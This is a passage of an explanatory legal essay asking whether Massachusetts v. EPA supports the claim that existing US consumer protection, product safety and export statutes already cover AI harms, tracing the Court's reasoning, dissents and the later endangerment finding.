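# Does Massachusetts v. EPA Show That Existing US Law Already Covers AI Harms?

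## The question and the legal ideas behind it

In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act, although Congress had defined that term long before any agency regulated such gases. The decision gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over a new problem without a new statute. The same reasoning might extend to artificial intelligence. Federal statutes already ban unfair treatment of consumers, allow recalls of dangerous products and control exports of sensitive technology. If these statutes also cover AI systems, Congress may not need to write a dedicated AI law.

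Congress has been slow to write a federal AI law. The White House gave lawmakers a blueprint in March 2026, but no federal framework had got out of committee by August, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). By September the industry itself was asking for regulation, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described a Congress and a president in no rush to respond. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress, but any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. So for now, the federal government has to rely mostly on statutes about other subjects to address AI-enabled harm (injury from an AI system's own output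 or action, or from a person using one).

### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress creates US federal agencies by statute, and statutes set their tasks, structure and budgets. An agency therefore has no general mandate to fix problems. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a legal overview by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, quotes the Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute" and its holding that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. If Congress has assigned a task to one department, the President cannot move it to another without a further act of Congress.

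The rule has exceptions. The Congressional Research Service says in a separate note that some agency actions have stood without statutory backing because Congress had gone along with a long-standing executive practice. That is not much help with AI, which is too new for such a practice to exist, so an official who wants to act on AI has to find statutory text that permits it.

The verb in those words matters because it shows whether Congress has required an agency to act or only permitted it to. An agency may not ignore a duty, and courts have ordered agencies to perform duties they had neglected. If Congress has only permitted an action, the President and the officials he appoints choose whether to take it, and they also decide which violations to pursue first. In either case, Congress controls the funding and can forbid an agency to spend anything on writing or enforcing a particular rule.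 A legal power can therefore go unused for decades.

### Rules, enforcement suits and licences

Agencies use their powers in several ways, and the differences between rules, suits and licences matter most for AI.

A rule applies to the future, usually to everyone in some class. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (as published by the National Archives), the general statute on how agencies work, defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect". A valid rule made under power that Congress delegated binds people much as a statute does. Making a rule takes time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), the agency usually publishes a proposal that names its legal authority, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), considers and answers them, and publishes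 a final text, which in most cases cannot take effect for another 30 days. Significant rules also go through a White House office that checks them against the President's policies. A court can still strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statute, violated the Constitution or skipped a required procedure.

An enforcement suit concerns what a particular company has done or is about to do. For example, once the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can bring a complaint before its own administrative judge, which may end in an order to stop, or ask a federal court for an injunction. The order binds the company in the case, but other companies read it too. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, has published an argument that such decisions can show the industry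 how existing law applies to AI as new problems arise, even though agencies are less tightly bound by precedent than courts.

Under a licensing system, conduct is unlawful until the agency permits it. Export control works this way. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a Commerce Department list of more than 3,000 items that require a licence to export, either to any country or to certain countries. For AI, the most important difference is probably that an agency with licensing power can stop something before it happens, whereas an agency that can only sue will often act after someone is hurt.

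### Why Congress writes in general terms

Many of these powers come from a general grant of authority, a provision that gives an agency power over a broad class of things or conduct without listing each one. The FTC's founding statute is a classic example. Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" in 1914, added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, and left the agency and the courts to work out what was unfair.

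Congress deliberately left unfair practices undefined. The congressional report on the 1914 bill warned that defining them would be "an endless task", and the Supreme Court agreed in 1931 that the meaning would have to emerge case by case. In a 1980 policy statement to two senators, the Federal Trade Commission explained that any complete list would quickly have gone out of date or left loopholes. One of the Commission's examples is a case it settled in 1973 against a company that had handed out free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them, a practice that a drafter in 1938 would probably not have thought to list.

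Congress also delegates because agencies have technical staff and can settle details that legislators cannot. Critics have long objected that the officials who write rules answer to voters less directly than members of Congress do, and may apply a statute in ways Congress never intended. Broad wording makes it possible to apply an old statute to a new technology such as AI, but it also makes people suspicious when an agency tries to do so.

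Legal scholars call such attempts "old law, new trick", and *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks* (2013) asks when judges will accept them. The Supreme Court rejected one in 2000, when it refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco under a broadly worded statute. The article notes that scholars have found it hard to reconcile that case with the Court's 2007 greenhouse gas decision, Massachusetts v. EPA.

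### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument from greenhouse gases to AI runs as follows:

1. A broad statutory definition can cover a thing its drafters never considered.
2. A showing of danger then activates the agency's power over that thing.
3. Courts would read such statutes the same way today.
4. AI systems fit the definitions in consumer protection, product safety and export law.
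5. Someone can make an agency act if it would rather not.
6. The powers that an agency reaches in this way fit the harms.

Conclusion: no new statute is needed.

Premises 1 and 2 generalise from what happened with greenhouse gases. Premise 3 is a claim about judges, and it is now harder to assume. Federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as deference. Under the major questions doctrine, they also want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power of vast economic and political significance.

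Premise 4 contains three claims, because each body of law has its own definitions. It could be true of export law and false of product safety law.

The importance of premise 5 depends on who is in office. An agency that wants to regulate AI does not need to be forced. If the agency is unwilling, the argument depends mostly on premise 5, because the agency's power protects no one unless someone can compel the agency to use it.

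Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook. Even if a statute covers AI, the powers it grants may not suit the harm. If addressing a harm requires inspecting a model before release, a power to sue the company for misleading its customers is a poor substitute.

The conclusion that no new statute is needed is also much broader than any single case could establish. The argument supports it only if the premises hold for every AI harm serious enough to deserve a federal response. One such harm outside all the statutes would defeat the conclusion, even if the argument were sound for the rest.

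### Four questions for each statute

Testing the argument means putting the same questions to each statute in turn:

- Coverage: do the statute's definitions, read as written, include the AI system or the conduct?
- Trigger: what finding or fact does the statute require before the agency may or must use its power? For greenhouse gases it was a judgment by EPA that emissions from new vehicles contribute to climate change, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated the ruling in 2014.
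- Tool: what can the agency do once the trigger is met? It might set standards, order a recall, sue or require a licence.
- Duty to act: does the statute oblige the agency to use the tool, or leave it the choice?

A statute can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for household advice. A customer in Ohio asks it how to clear a blocked drain and follows its answer, which leads them to mix two cleaning products. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the customer is hospitalized.

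The FTC's statute covers the company because it is in business and the ban on unfair practices does not depend on the technology. The trigger is harder to meet. Under the test in Federal Trade Commission (2025), an official summary of the agency's powers, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A serious health risk can count as substantial injury. But the company would reply that consumers could have avoided the injury because the bottles carried warnings, and that the good advice millions of other people got outweighs the harm.

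Even if the Commission wins that argument, it can mainly just order the company to stop. Fines generally apply only if the company breaks that order or has broken an existing rule. To win compensation for the customer after its own proceeding, the Commission would have to bring another suit and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A bad answer about drains is unlikely to meet that standard. The statute also does not require other companies to seek approval before they launch a chatbot.

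The statute does not let the customer force the Commission to act, since it says the Commission "may" issue a complaint, not that it must. The Commission's 1980 statement mentions that it rejected a petition for fuller disclosure about the propellants in aerosol cans because bodies with more suitable expertise or jurisdiction were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons.

Other statutes fail at different steps. Export law can control software, so it might cover the chatbot, but an American's use of it at home is not an export, so the trigger is missing. Product safety law may not cover the chatbot at all, because it defines a consumer product as an "article", and a chatbot is not obviously one.

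### Some harms, most harms, or no need for a statute

"Existing law already covers AI" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

The weakest version of the claim is that existing law applies to some AI harms, which hardly anyone disputes. The Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that officials, advocates, academics and companies broadly agreed that government should use the laws it has, though what that means in practice "remains murky". People can hold this view and still want new legislation. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in November that frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, are not exempt from existing laws, and also called on Congress to do more. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor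 Zephyr Teachout similarly argues that liability and consumer protection law already apply to dangerous AI products, and that Congress should strengthen those laws and add safety laws.

A stronger version is that existing law reaches most AI harms. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations comes close to this. It predicts that most regulators who check their own statutes will find that they can already make rules for AI in their field, but grants that some uses probably fall outside those powers and may need new statutes. This is plausible for agencies that oversee a single industry. It is less helpful for harms that belong to no particular industry, and an agency with the power to make a rule may not use it. Klarman and Conner (2024), in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, counted more than 80 steps the executive branch could take without Congress. One was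 to require federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of US workers, to test automated employment systems before using them. Nearly all of the steps depend on an administration that wants to take them, and even Klarman and Conner had "little doubt" that together they would not be enough.

The strongest version is the conclusion of the six-premise argument, that existing law makes a dedicated statute unnecessary. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, comes closest to defending it. "AI is already regulated", he writes, because general law governs conduct and harm whatever the technology. But he does not say that Congress should never act. He wants lawmakers to name a specific danger and show why current law falls short before they legislate, so his position is more of a rule about the burden of proof. Much of the law he relies on also does not depend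 on agencies, including negligence, warranties and a Canadian tribunal's decision that held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot had invented. Those may be good reasons to go slowly on legislation, but *Massachusetts v. EPA* lends them little support, since it concerned what an agency may regulate.

The Institute for Law & AI gives the opposite answer, a plain "no", but to a narrower question. It asked whether existing powers could support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the creation and spread of frontier models. Chisholm would presumably not want such a system. The two could therefore agree on nearly everything current statutes allow and still disagree about whether Congress should pass a new one, because they differ on whether the law should wait until a harm appears.

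The same facts about old statutes can support opposite conclusions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, responded to a federal request for ideas on deregulating AI. It accepted that Congress and the agencies had written many of the relevant laws without AI in mind, and took that as a reason for more protection. Chisholm instead sees the generality of those laws as a reason to try them first.

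## What the Supreme Court decided in Massachusetts v. EPA

*Massachusetts v. EPA* began with a petition that EPA turned down. In October 1999 the International Center for Technology Assessment and 18 other private groups, many of them environmental or solar energy organisations, asked the agency to limit four greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons. According to EPA's formal reply, *Control of Emissions From New Highway Vehicles and Engines* (2003), the groups argued that the gases met the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant, that they might well endanger the public, and that carmakers could reduce them, mostly by building cars that burn less fuel. They also argued that EPA had already made the finding that obliged it to regulate, because it had described the dangers of climate change on its own website.

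The groups could quote EPA's own lawyers on the definition. In 1998 Jonathan Cannon, then the agency's general counsel, concluded that EPA had the power to regulate carbon dioxide, although it had so far chosen not to. His successor, Gary Guzy, repeated this to a congressional committee two weeks before the groups filed their petition.

EPA asked for public comments in January 2001 and got about 50,000, most of them short emails in support. By the time it replied, a new administration had taken office and the agency had reversed its legal position. EPA (2003) announced the refusal in a press release that August and gave two reasons: Congress had not authorised it to regulate greenhouse gases to address climate change, and even if Congress had, this was not the time to regulate them. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office, said Congress must provide "clear legal authority" before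 EPA could act on such a fundamental issue.

In Massachusetts v. EPA, the agency denied that it had the power to regulate, and outsiders insisted that it did. In most disputes over an old statute, the agency claims a power and the companies it wants to regulate object. The case is therefore a closer match than most for AI under an administration that prefers not to regulate.

Massachusetts and 11 other states joined the challenge to the refusal, along with several local governments. Ten states and six trade associations, including the carmakers', took EPA's side. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2005 by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Randolph assumed that EPA had the power to regulate and thought the agency could decline to do so on policy grounds, while Judge Sentelle thought the challengers had no right to sue. The Supreme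 Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Massachusetts et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2007), with Justice John Paul Stevens writing for the majority. The Court first held that Massachusetts could sue because it stood to lose coastal land to rising seas. It then held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, and that the Act did not allow EPA's reasons for refusing to regulate them.

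### The words of the Clean Air Act

Section 202(a)(1) of the Act gives EPA its power over vehicle emissions. It is one long sentence, and its parts answer the questions about coverage, trigger, tool and duty:

- The EPA Administrator "shall by regulation prescribe" standards. The tool is therefore a rule, and "shall" makes it a duty.
- The standards apply to "any air pollutant from any class or classes of new motor vehicles". This settles coverage, and it also confines the power to new vehicles and their engines.
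- The pollutants must be ones that "in his judgment cause, or contribute to, air pollution". The trigger is a judgment by the Administrator, and a contribution to the pollution is enough.
- That pollution must be such as "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Before 1977 the text required pollution "which endangers" the public. Congress loosened it to endorse a 1976 appeals court decision that EPA may act to prevent harm before it is certain that the harm will come.

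Under section 302(h), "welfare" covers the weather and the climate, along with things such as soil, crops and visibility. Damage to the climate therefore counts as harm under the Act, even if nobody can show that it has made a particular person ill.

The main dispute was over section 302(g), which defines an air pollutant as "any air pollution agent or combination of such agents". The definition is very wide. It includes any physical, chemical, biological or radioactive "substance or matter" that someone emits into the ambient (outdoor) air or that "otherwise enters the ambient air". It also includes the precursors from which other pollutants form.

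Stevens read these words literally. Congress used "any" more than once, and the Supreme Court had held in an earlier case that the word covers things "of whatever kind". So the definition covers "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". He treated whatever comes after "including" as part of the class, so a substance qualifies if it is physical or chemical and enters the air. All four gases plainly qualify, and Stevens concluded that the statute is "unambiguous".

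In 2007 courts still owed deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Because Stevens found nothing unclear in this one, the Court owed EPA no deference. It interpreted the statute itself and reached the opposite conclusion from the agency's. The end of deference in 2024 therefore does not undermine this part of the decision.

### An air pollutant is not necessarily a dangerous one

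The Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's definition of air pollutants. It did not find that they are dangerous, though people often remember the case that way, and EPA had not made that finding either. Congress gave EPA the job of judging whether the gases endanger anyone, and EPA's duty to regulate them depends on that judgment.

The opinion left EPA with three ways to respond:

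- If it found that the gases contribute to dangerous pollution, it would have to set standards for new vehicles, with considerable freedom over their timing and content.
- If it found that they do not contribute to climate change, it could stop there.
- If it could not or would not decide, it would have to give a reasonable explanation.

The Court did not choose among them and expressly did not decide "whether on remand EPA must make an endangerment finding" (remand is the return of a case for a new decision). EPA made the finding in 2009.

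The opinion is easy to misread this way because its pages on standing (the right to sue) say that rising seas have already begun to cover the Massachusetts coast and that the risk of catastrophe is remote but real. The Court based those statements on sworn declarations that EPA did not contest, and used them to decide that the state had enough at stake to sue. Section 202 requires a different judgment, which the Administrator must make.

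However, the questions of coverage and danger are not quite as separate as this suggests. In a footnote, Stevens added that the gases are "unquestionably" agents of air pollution because they enter the air and tend to warm the atmosphere. So the holding on coverage also depended to some extent on what the gases do. This caused no difficulty because no party disputed it. If a substance's effects were in dispute, a court might struggle to keep the two questions apart.

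Of the six premises in the argument, the decision directly supports only premise 1, that a broad definition can cover something its drafters never considered. On premise 2, it establishes only what a finding of danger would require EPA to do under this section.

### Breadth as a guard against obsolescence

The most useful passage for an argument about AI comes at the end of the Court's discussion of coverage. Stevens conceded that the Congresses that wrote section 202 may not have realised that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. But he wrote that they did understand that, without flexibility, the Act would soon become obsolete as circumstances and science changed. He read the broad wording as "an intentional effort to confer the flexibility necessary to forestall such obsolescence". He also quoted a 1998 decision involving Pennsylvania's prisons, in which the Court had said that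 a statute's application to situations Congress did not expressly anticipate "demonstrates breadth" rather than ambiguity.

Replacing fossil fuels with language models in this passage would not settle premise 1, because Stevens wrote it after he had already found the text unambiguous. The passage explains why a broad definition should stay broad when something new comes along, but it doesn't justify stretching a narrow one. Stevens inferred the purpose from the wording and cited no hearing or committee report to show that Congress had obsolescence in mind. A lawyer who wants to use the passage for another statute would first have to show that the statute is equally broad.

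The drafters of the Clean Air Act also knew more about climate change than the drafters of consumer law in 1938 could have known about AI. In 1970 a federal environmental council reported that man "may be changing his weather", and a senator mentioned the council's conclusions in the debate on the bill. Congress then named climate among the things it wanted to protect, though it probably did not foresee that carbon dioxide from ordinary cars would be a main cause of the damage. This gives some support to the argument that existing law covers AI harms where a statute names the injury and leaves the cause open, as the ban on unfair practices roughly does, but much less where Congress named the kind of thing that must cause the injury.

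### What Congress did afterwards

EPA's main argument was that Congress had known about climate change for decades and had repeatedly chosen to study it. Congress set up a national climate programme in 1978 and told EPA in 1987 to propose a climate policy. When it last overhauled the Clean Air Act, in 1990, it declined to adopt binding limits on carbon dioxide from vehicles, yet wrote a detailed scheme for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. EPA argued that Congress would have written a similar scheme for greenhouse gases if it had wanted the agency to regulate them.

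According to EPA, public commenters disagreed about what the Act's mention of carbon dioxide meant. Opponents of the petition pointed out that the only section to name carbon dioxide authorised "nonregulatory" measures and barred its own use as a basis for mandatory controls. Supporters cited the Act's reference to carbon dioxide as an air pollutant.

The Supreme Court gave the argument from later history almost no weight. It wrote that later Congresses' failure to enact binding limits "tells us nothing about what Congress meant" when it amended section 202 in 1970 and 1977. It also saw no conflict between the research statutes and regulation, since an agency can study a problem while regulating it. Stevens was "puzzled" that anyone would infer from a special scheme for ozone that the general definition excludes a different problem.

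This seems right as a matter of evidence. A bill can fail because most members oppose it, because they dislike its details, or because they think the agency already has the power. Guzy had made a related point in a letter to Congress that several commenters cited. He wrote that an agency keeps its existing discretion to set standards when Congress decides not to require them.

EPA also argued that carmakers could cut carbon dioxide only by improving fuel economy, and that Congress had assigned mileage standards to the Department of Transportation. The Court replied that the two agencies' duties may overlap, but that the agencies could still avoid inconsistency. The same reasoning could apply when more than one agency has authority over an AI product, such as a medical chatbot.

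Lower courts have followed the ruling on later history. In 2012, appeals judge Brown raised many of the same arguments in a dissent. Sentelle, Rogers and Tatel (2012) answered that the Supreme Court had already rejected them and that, as Brown acknowledged, her disagreement was with that Court. Sentelle had joined in upholding EPA's refusal in 2005.

By the same reasoning, the AI bills that have stalled in Congress don't change the powers granted by older statutes, though an enacted bill could, as the tobacco companies' case against the FDA had shown.

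### Why tobacco came out differently

EPA's best precedent was a case the government had lost seven years earlier. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The agency then banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising. The statute it relied on covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and nicotine affects the body. Justice Stephen Breyer observed in his dissent that the majority never denied that cigarettes fit the statute's literal wording.

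O'Connor (2000), in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, held for five justices that the FDA had no power over tobacco products as companies ordinarily sell them, even if they literally fit the statute's wording. She first reasoned that if cigarettes were devices under the statute, the FDA would have to ban them. The statute lets the agency leave a device on the market only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe for its intended use, and the FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 people a year.

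But Congress clearly meant cigarettes to stay on sale. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, several of them about warnings and advertising, while the FDA kept telling it that the agency had no jurisdiction. O'Connor relied on what Congress had enacted and what it had believed about the FDA's powers at the time. She said she was not relying on the bills Congress had rejected. She also wrote that in "extraordinary cases" a court should hesitate before reading an unclear statute as an implicit delegation. She did not believe that Congress would delegate a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion".

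Stevens, who had dissented in the tobacco case, distinguished it on two grounds. First, regulating greenhouse gases would not lead to a ban. EPA would set emission standards, and the Act would require it to allow time for the technology to develop and to consider the cost. Second, Congress had not passed later statutes that made sense only if EPA lacked the power to regulate these gases. EPA had never disclaimed that power before 2003, and had affirmed it in 1998.

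Both distinctions are sound, but neither addresses O'Connor's last point. EPA had argued that limits on greenhouse gases would have even greater economic and political repercussions than tobacco regulation. Stevens replied only that there is "nothing counterintuitive" about letting EPA curb emissions that upset the climate. He did not ask whether Congress would have delegated so large a decision in general terms.

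The votes do not suggest that the justices had agreed on how to reconcile the two cases. All four dissenters in the 2000 tobacco case joined the majority in 2007. Of the three justices from the 2000 majority who also took part in 2007, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented, and only Anthony Kennedy was in the majority again. Congress later gave the FDA authority over tobacco in a 2009 statute, which Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* mentions in its summary of the case.

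### Which reasons for refusing count

EPA had said that it would not regulate greenhouse gases even if it could. It preferred voluntary programmes and thought rules for cars alone would be a "piecemeal approach" to a global problem. It also worried that such rules might weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries. Finally, it cited the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and had written in a 2001 report that the link between greenhouse gases and warming "cannot be unequivocally established".

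The Supreme Court rejected these reasons. Stevens wrote that "EPA must ground its reasons for action or inaction in the statute." The Act makes the duty to regulate depend on the Administrator's "judgment", but that judgment must be about whether a pollutant contributes to dangerous pollution, and is not "a roving license to ignore the statutory text". Voluntary programmes and foreign negotiations have no bearing on whether a gas warms the planet. Scientific uncertainty could justify inaction only if it was so profound that EPA could not reach a reasoned judgment, in which case EPA had to say so.

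This requirement is limited. The Court did not order EPA to regulate, and it left open whether policy concerns could influence what the agency did after a finding of danger. It also said that judicial review of a refusal to make a rule is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". It distinguished such refusals from decisions not to bring an enforcement case, which courts ordinarily do not review. The Clean Air Act expressly let challengers take EPA's refusal to court.

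Scalia (2007), in his dissent in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, thought even this went too far. He agreed that once the Administrator makes a judgment, it must be about danger. But he found nothing in the Act about when the Administrator must make one or what reasons justify putting it off. He wrote that Congress knows how to force a decision when it wants to, and cited a statute that had given the Labor Department 120 days to rule on complaints about misused funds. He thought any agency would sensibly consider the effects on foreign policy and other programmes before entering a new field. He added that EPA had in fact pleaded scientific uncertainty at length, and quoted more than a page of its reasoning to prove it.

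Scalia has a fair point about the text, since the majority cites no provision that requires EPA to make a judgment whenever somebody files a petition. But if EPA could postpone its judgment because it preferred another policy, as his alternative would allow, the word "shall" in section 202 would bind only an Administrator who already wanted to regulate. Scalia does not fully confront this problem. He was willing to assume that there is some limit to delay, but the limit he described, that the Administrator must have a "reasonable basis" for delaying, would be easy to meet if ordinary policy preferences qualified.

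### Scalia's reading of "air pollutant"

On coverage, Scalia objected that the majority had read only half of the definition of a pollutant. Greenhouse gases meet the requirement that a pollutant be a substance that enters the air. But a pollutant must also be an "air pollution agent", and he said the Court "simply pretends" those words are not there.

Stevens and Scalia disagreed about the word "including". Stevens took it to mean that everything listed after the word belongs to the class before it. Scalia answered with an example from the government's brief, "any American automobile, including any truck or minivan". Nobody would think this phrase covers a minivan made abroad, because "American" limits the examples too. On his reading, "air pollution agent" limits "substance or matter" in the same way, so a gas counts only if it pollutes the air.

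The Act does not define "air pollution", so Scalia would have deferred to EPA, which understood it as impurities in the air at or near ground level. Carbon dioxide is spread fairly evenly through the atmosphere up to the lower stratosphere, and he did not think its build-up there was what people mean by dirty air. He cited a dictionary that defines "pollute" as to make impure or unclean. He wrote that if the majority were right, everything airborne, "from Frisbees to flatulence", would be a pollutant.

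Scalia's reading of "including" is at least plausible, and the majority never answers the minivan example directly. His account of air pollution is weaker. As the majority points out in a footnote, Congress did not limit "ambient air" to the layer near the ground. Congress also listed effects on weather and climate among the harms that air pollution might do. EPA could reply that this list concerns harms and does not settle which substances are pollutants. But the list, which Scalia does not discuss, is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing the climate is not the sort of thing air pollution does. The dissent seems to have disappointed even some who might have agreed with it. *Justice Scalia's Unsatisfying Dissent*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that there were many powerful arguments against the majority's reading, but that Scalia's opinion was not particularly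 compelling.

On the most literal reading, even a Frisbee is an air pollutant, because it is matter and someone who throws it puts it in the air. The majority's footnote suggests a reason to exclude it, since a Frisbee does nothing to the air that would make it an agent of pollution. But even if it did qualify, EPA could not regulate it under section 202, because Frisbees are not emitted by cars and do not create dangerous air pollution. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Stratosphere, Troposphere, Whatever* quotes Massachusetts's lawyer making much the same point at oral argument. He said that Congress had defined pollutants comprehensively so as not to prejudge which might turn out to be harmful, and that EPA regulates only those it finds to be dangerous.

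Scalia's example of flatulence is more apt than he may have intended, because flatulence contains methane. Nagle (2014), in *The Clean Air Act Applies to Greenhouse Gases*, a post by a law professor, notes that methane from cattle has become a real issue in debates over climate regulation. EPA has disavowed any intention to regulate it but has never questioned its authority to do so. Methane from a cow is the same gas as methane from an exhaust pipe, so a definition that covered only one would be odder than a definition that covered both.

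The examples therefore don't defeat the majority's reading, but only because the required finding of danger excludes the trivial cases. Where a provision has no such limit, a very broad definition can cause serious problems. The Court faced that problem in 2014 in *UARG v EPA*, a case about permits for factories and other fixed sources of pollution. Scalia, this time writing for the Court, accepted that the general definition of "air pollutant" includes greenhouse gases. But he held that the Act did not let EPA require a permit from a source solely because of its greenhouse gas emissions, since the same term can have a narrower meaning in a particular provision. So the 2007 ruling does not decide every question about greenhouse gases, even within the Clean Air Act.

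### Applying the ruling to another statute

A lawyer who wants to apply a different statute to AI can use the Court's method. The Court read the words Congress enacted and decided whether they covered the new thing, regardless of what the drafters had in mind or whether Congress had named it. The lawyer can also use this method to answer the objection that Congress would not be debating AI bills if it thought the old statutes were enough.

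The result in *Massachusetts v. EPA* is harder to apply to other laws, because the Court relied mostly on the words "any" and "substance or matter", which those laws may not contain. The 2007 opinion cannot settle whether a chatbot is an "article" under product safety law. The ban on unfair practices doesn't list the things it covers, so an argument under it is about the company's conduct from the start.

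The duty to regulate does not automatically carry over to other statutes either. If section 202 had said "may" instead of "shall", the Court could still have held that it covered greenhouse gases, but EPA could have found them dangerous and chosen not to regulate them.

The tobacco case shows that even when a statute's definition seems to fit a product, a court may also consider the consequences of covering it. Suppose a statute bans the sale of any covered product unless its maker can prove it safe, and an agency decides the statute covers general-purpose chatbots. No developer can currently prove that such a system will never give dangerous advice, so a strict safety requirement might force the agency to take all of them off the market. A court could well conclude, as O'Connor did about cigarettes, that Congress cannot have meant this, and that the statute does not cover chatbots at all.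 An agency that only sets standards, gives companies time to comply and considers cost is much closer to EPA's position in 2007.

If the agency's officials keep telling Congress that they have no power over AI, and Congress passes AI statutes on that understanding, a later official who claims the power will face the argument that defeated the FDA. EPA avoided that argument largely because Cannon had written in 1998 that EPA could regulate carbon dioxide.

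## The finding of danger and what became of greenhouse gas rules

*Massachusetts v. EPA* left the agency to judge whether greenhouse gases endanger the public. EPA found in December 2009 that they do, and withdrew that finding in February 2026 under a different president. The wording of section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which gives EPA its power over vehicle emissions, was the same on both dates.

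### Acting before the harm is certain

The sentence applies to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Congress chose those words after a dispute over leaded petrol. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued. At the time, the Act's section on fuels let EPA restrict an additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health or welfare. Ethyl argued that this wording required EPA to prove that lead from exhaust had already harmed people.

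In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air pollution rules, held by five votes to four that a risk of harm is enough to show endangerment, without proof of actual harm. How large the risk must be depends on how severe the harm would be, so a small chance of a grave harm can count as much as a large chance of a mild one. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote, "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." EPA still needed a rational basis in the evidence and could not act on a guess.

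Ethyl also argued that people take in lead from food, water and paint as well as from the air, and that EPA had not shown car exhaust to be dangerous by itself. The court let EPA treat exhaust as one part of a cumulative burden, and Congress endorsed this approach too in its 1977 amendment. A pollutant from cars only has to "contribute to" dangerous pollution, so it need not be the main cause. In *Bluewater Network v. EPA*, a 2004 case about snowmobiles, the D.C. Circuit added that "contribute" does not by itself imply a share of any particular size.

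An official worried about AI harms that have not happened yet would want a trigger like this one, but Congress wrote it for air pollution. Whether premise 2 of the argument holds, that a showing of danger activates the agency's power, depends on the trigger in whichever statute the official has to use.

### How EPA made the finding

The administration that lost in the Supreme Court in April 2007 never made the finding of danger. Instead, in July 2008 it published a long notice asking for comments, in which the EPA Administrator warned that regulating greenhouse gases under the Act "could result in an unprecedented expansion of EPA authority". A new administration proposed a finding in April 2009, received more than 380,000 comments, and issued the final finding that December, 32 months after the ruling.

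In the first of the finding's two parts, EPA concluded that the build-up of six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endangers both health and welfare. The six were the four in the 1999 petition plus perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride, and EPA treated the combination as a single pollutant. It relied on large reviews of the literature by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council rather than doing new climate research. From these reviews it concluded that warming would raise the risk of illness and death through heat, worse air quality and extreme weather, and would damage coasts, farming, forests and water supplies, among other things.

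In the second part, EPA found that new vehicles, which emit four of the six gases, contribute to this build-up. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the 2009 estimate, based on 2005 emissions data, put the vehicles' share at 4.3 percent of the annual world total. EPA admitted in 2009 that it would usually expect a larger share before it regulated a local pollutant. But it reasoned that almost every source of greenhouse gases is small compared with the total, so "contributors must do their part" even if their percentages are low. This is a fair use of "contribute", since otherwise EPA could not regulate any source of a problem that has many small sources. The agency's later leaders found this step the easiest to attack.

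The finding did not require carmakers to do anything. EPA published the first standards in May 2010, for cars of model year 2012.

Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in the D.C. Circuit, where Judges Sentelle, Rogers and Tatel unanimously upheld it in 2012. The challengers argued that EPA had handed its judgment over to outside bodies such as the UN panel. The judges held that agencies normally form judgments by reading the existing science, and that EPA "is not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" each time. They cited *Ethyl* in rejecting the argument that too much remained uncertain. The challengers also argued that EPA should have considered whether the resulting rules would do much good. The judges held that the text of section 202 and the 2007 decision ruled this out, because the finding depends on whether the pollution is dangerous and whether vehicles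 contribute to it. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the ruling. In 2010 and 2022, EPA denied petitions to reconsider the finding.

### Six million permits

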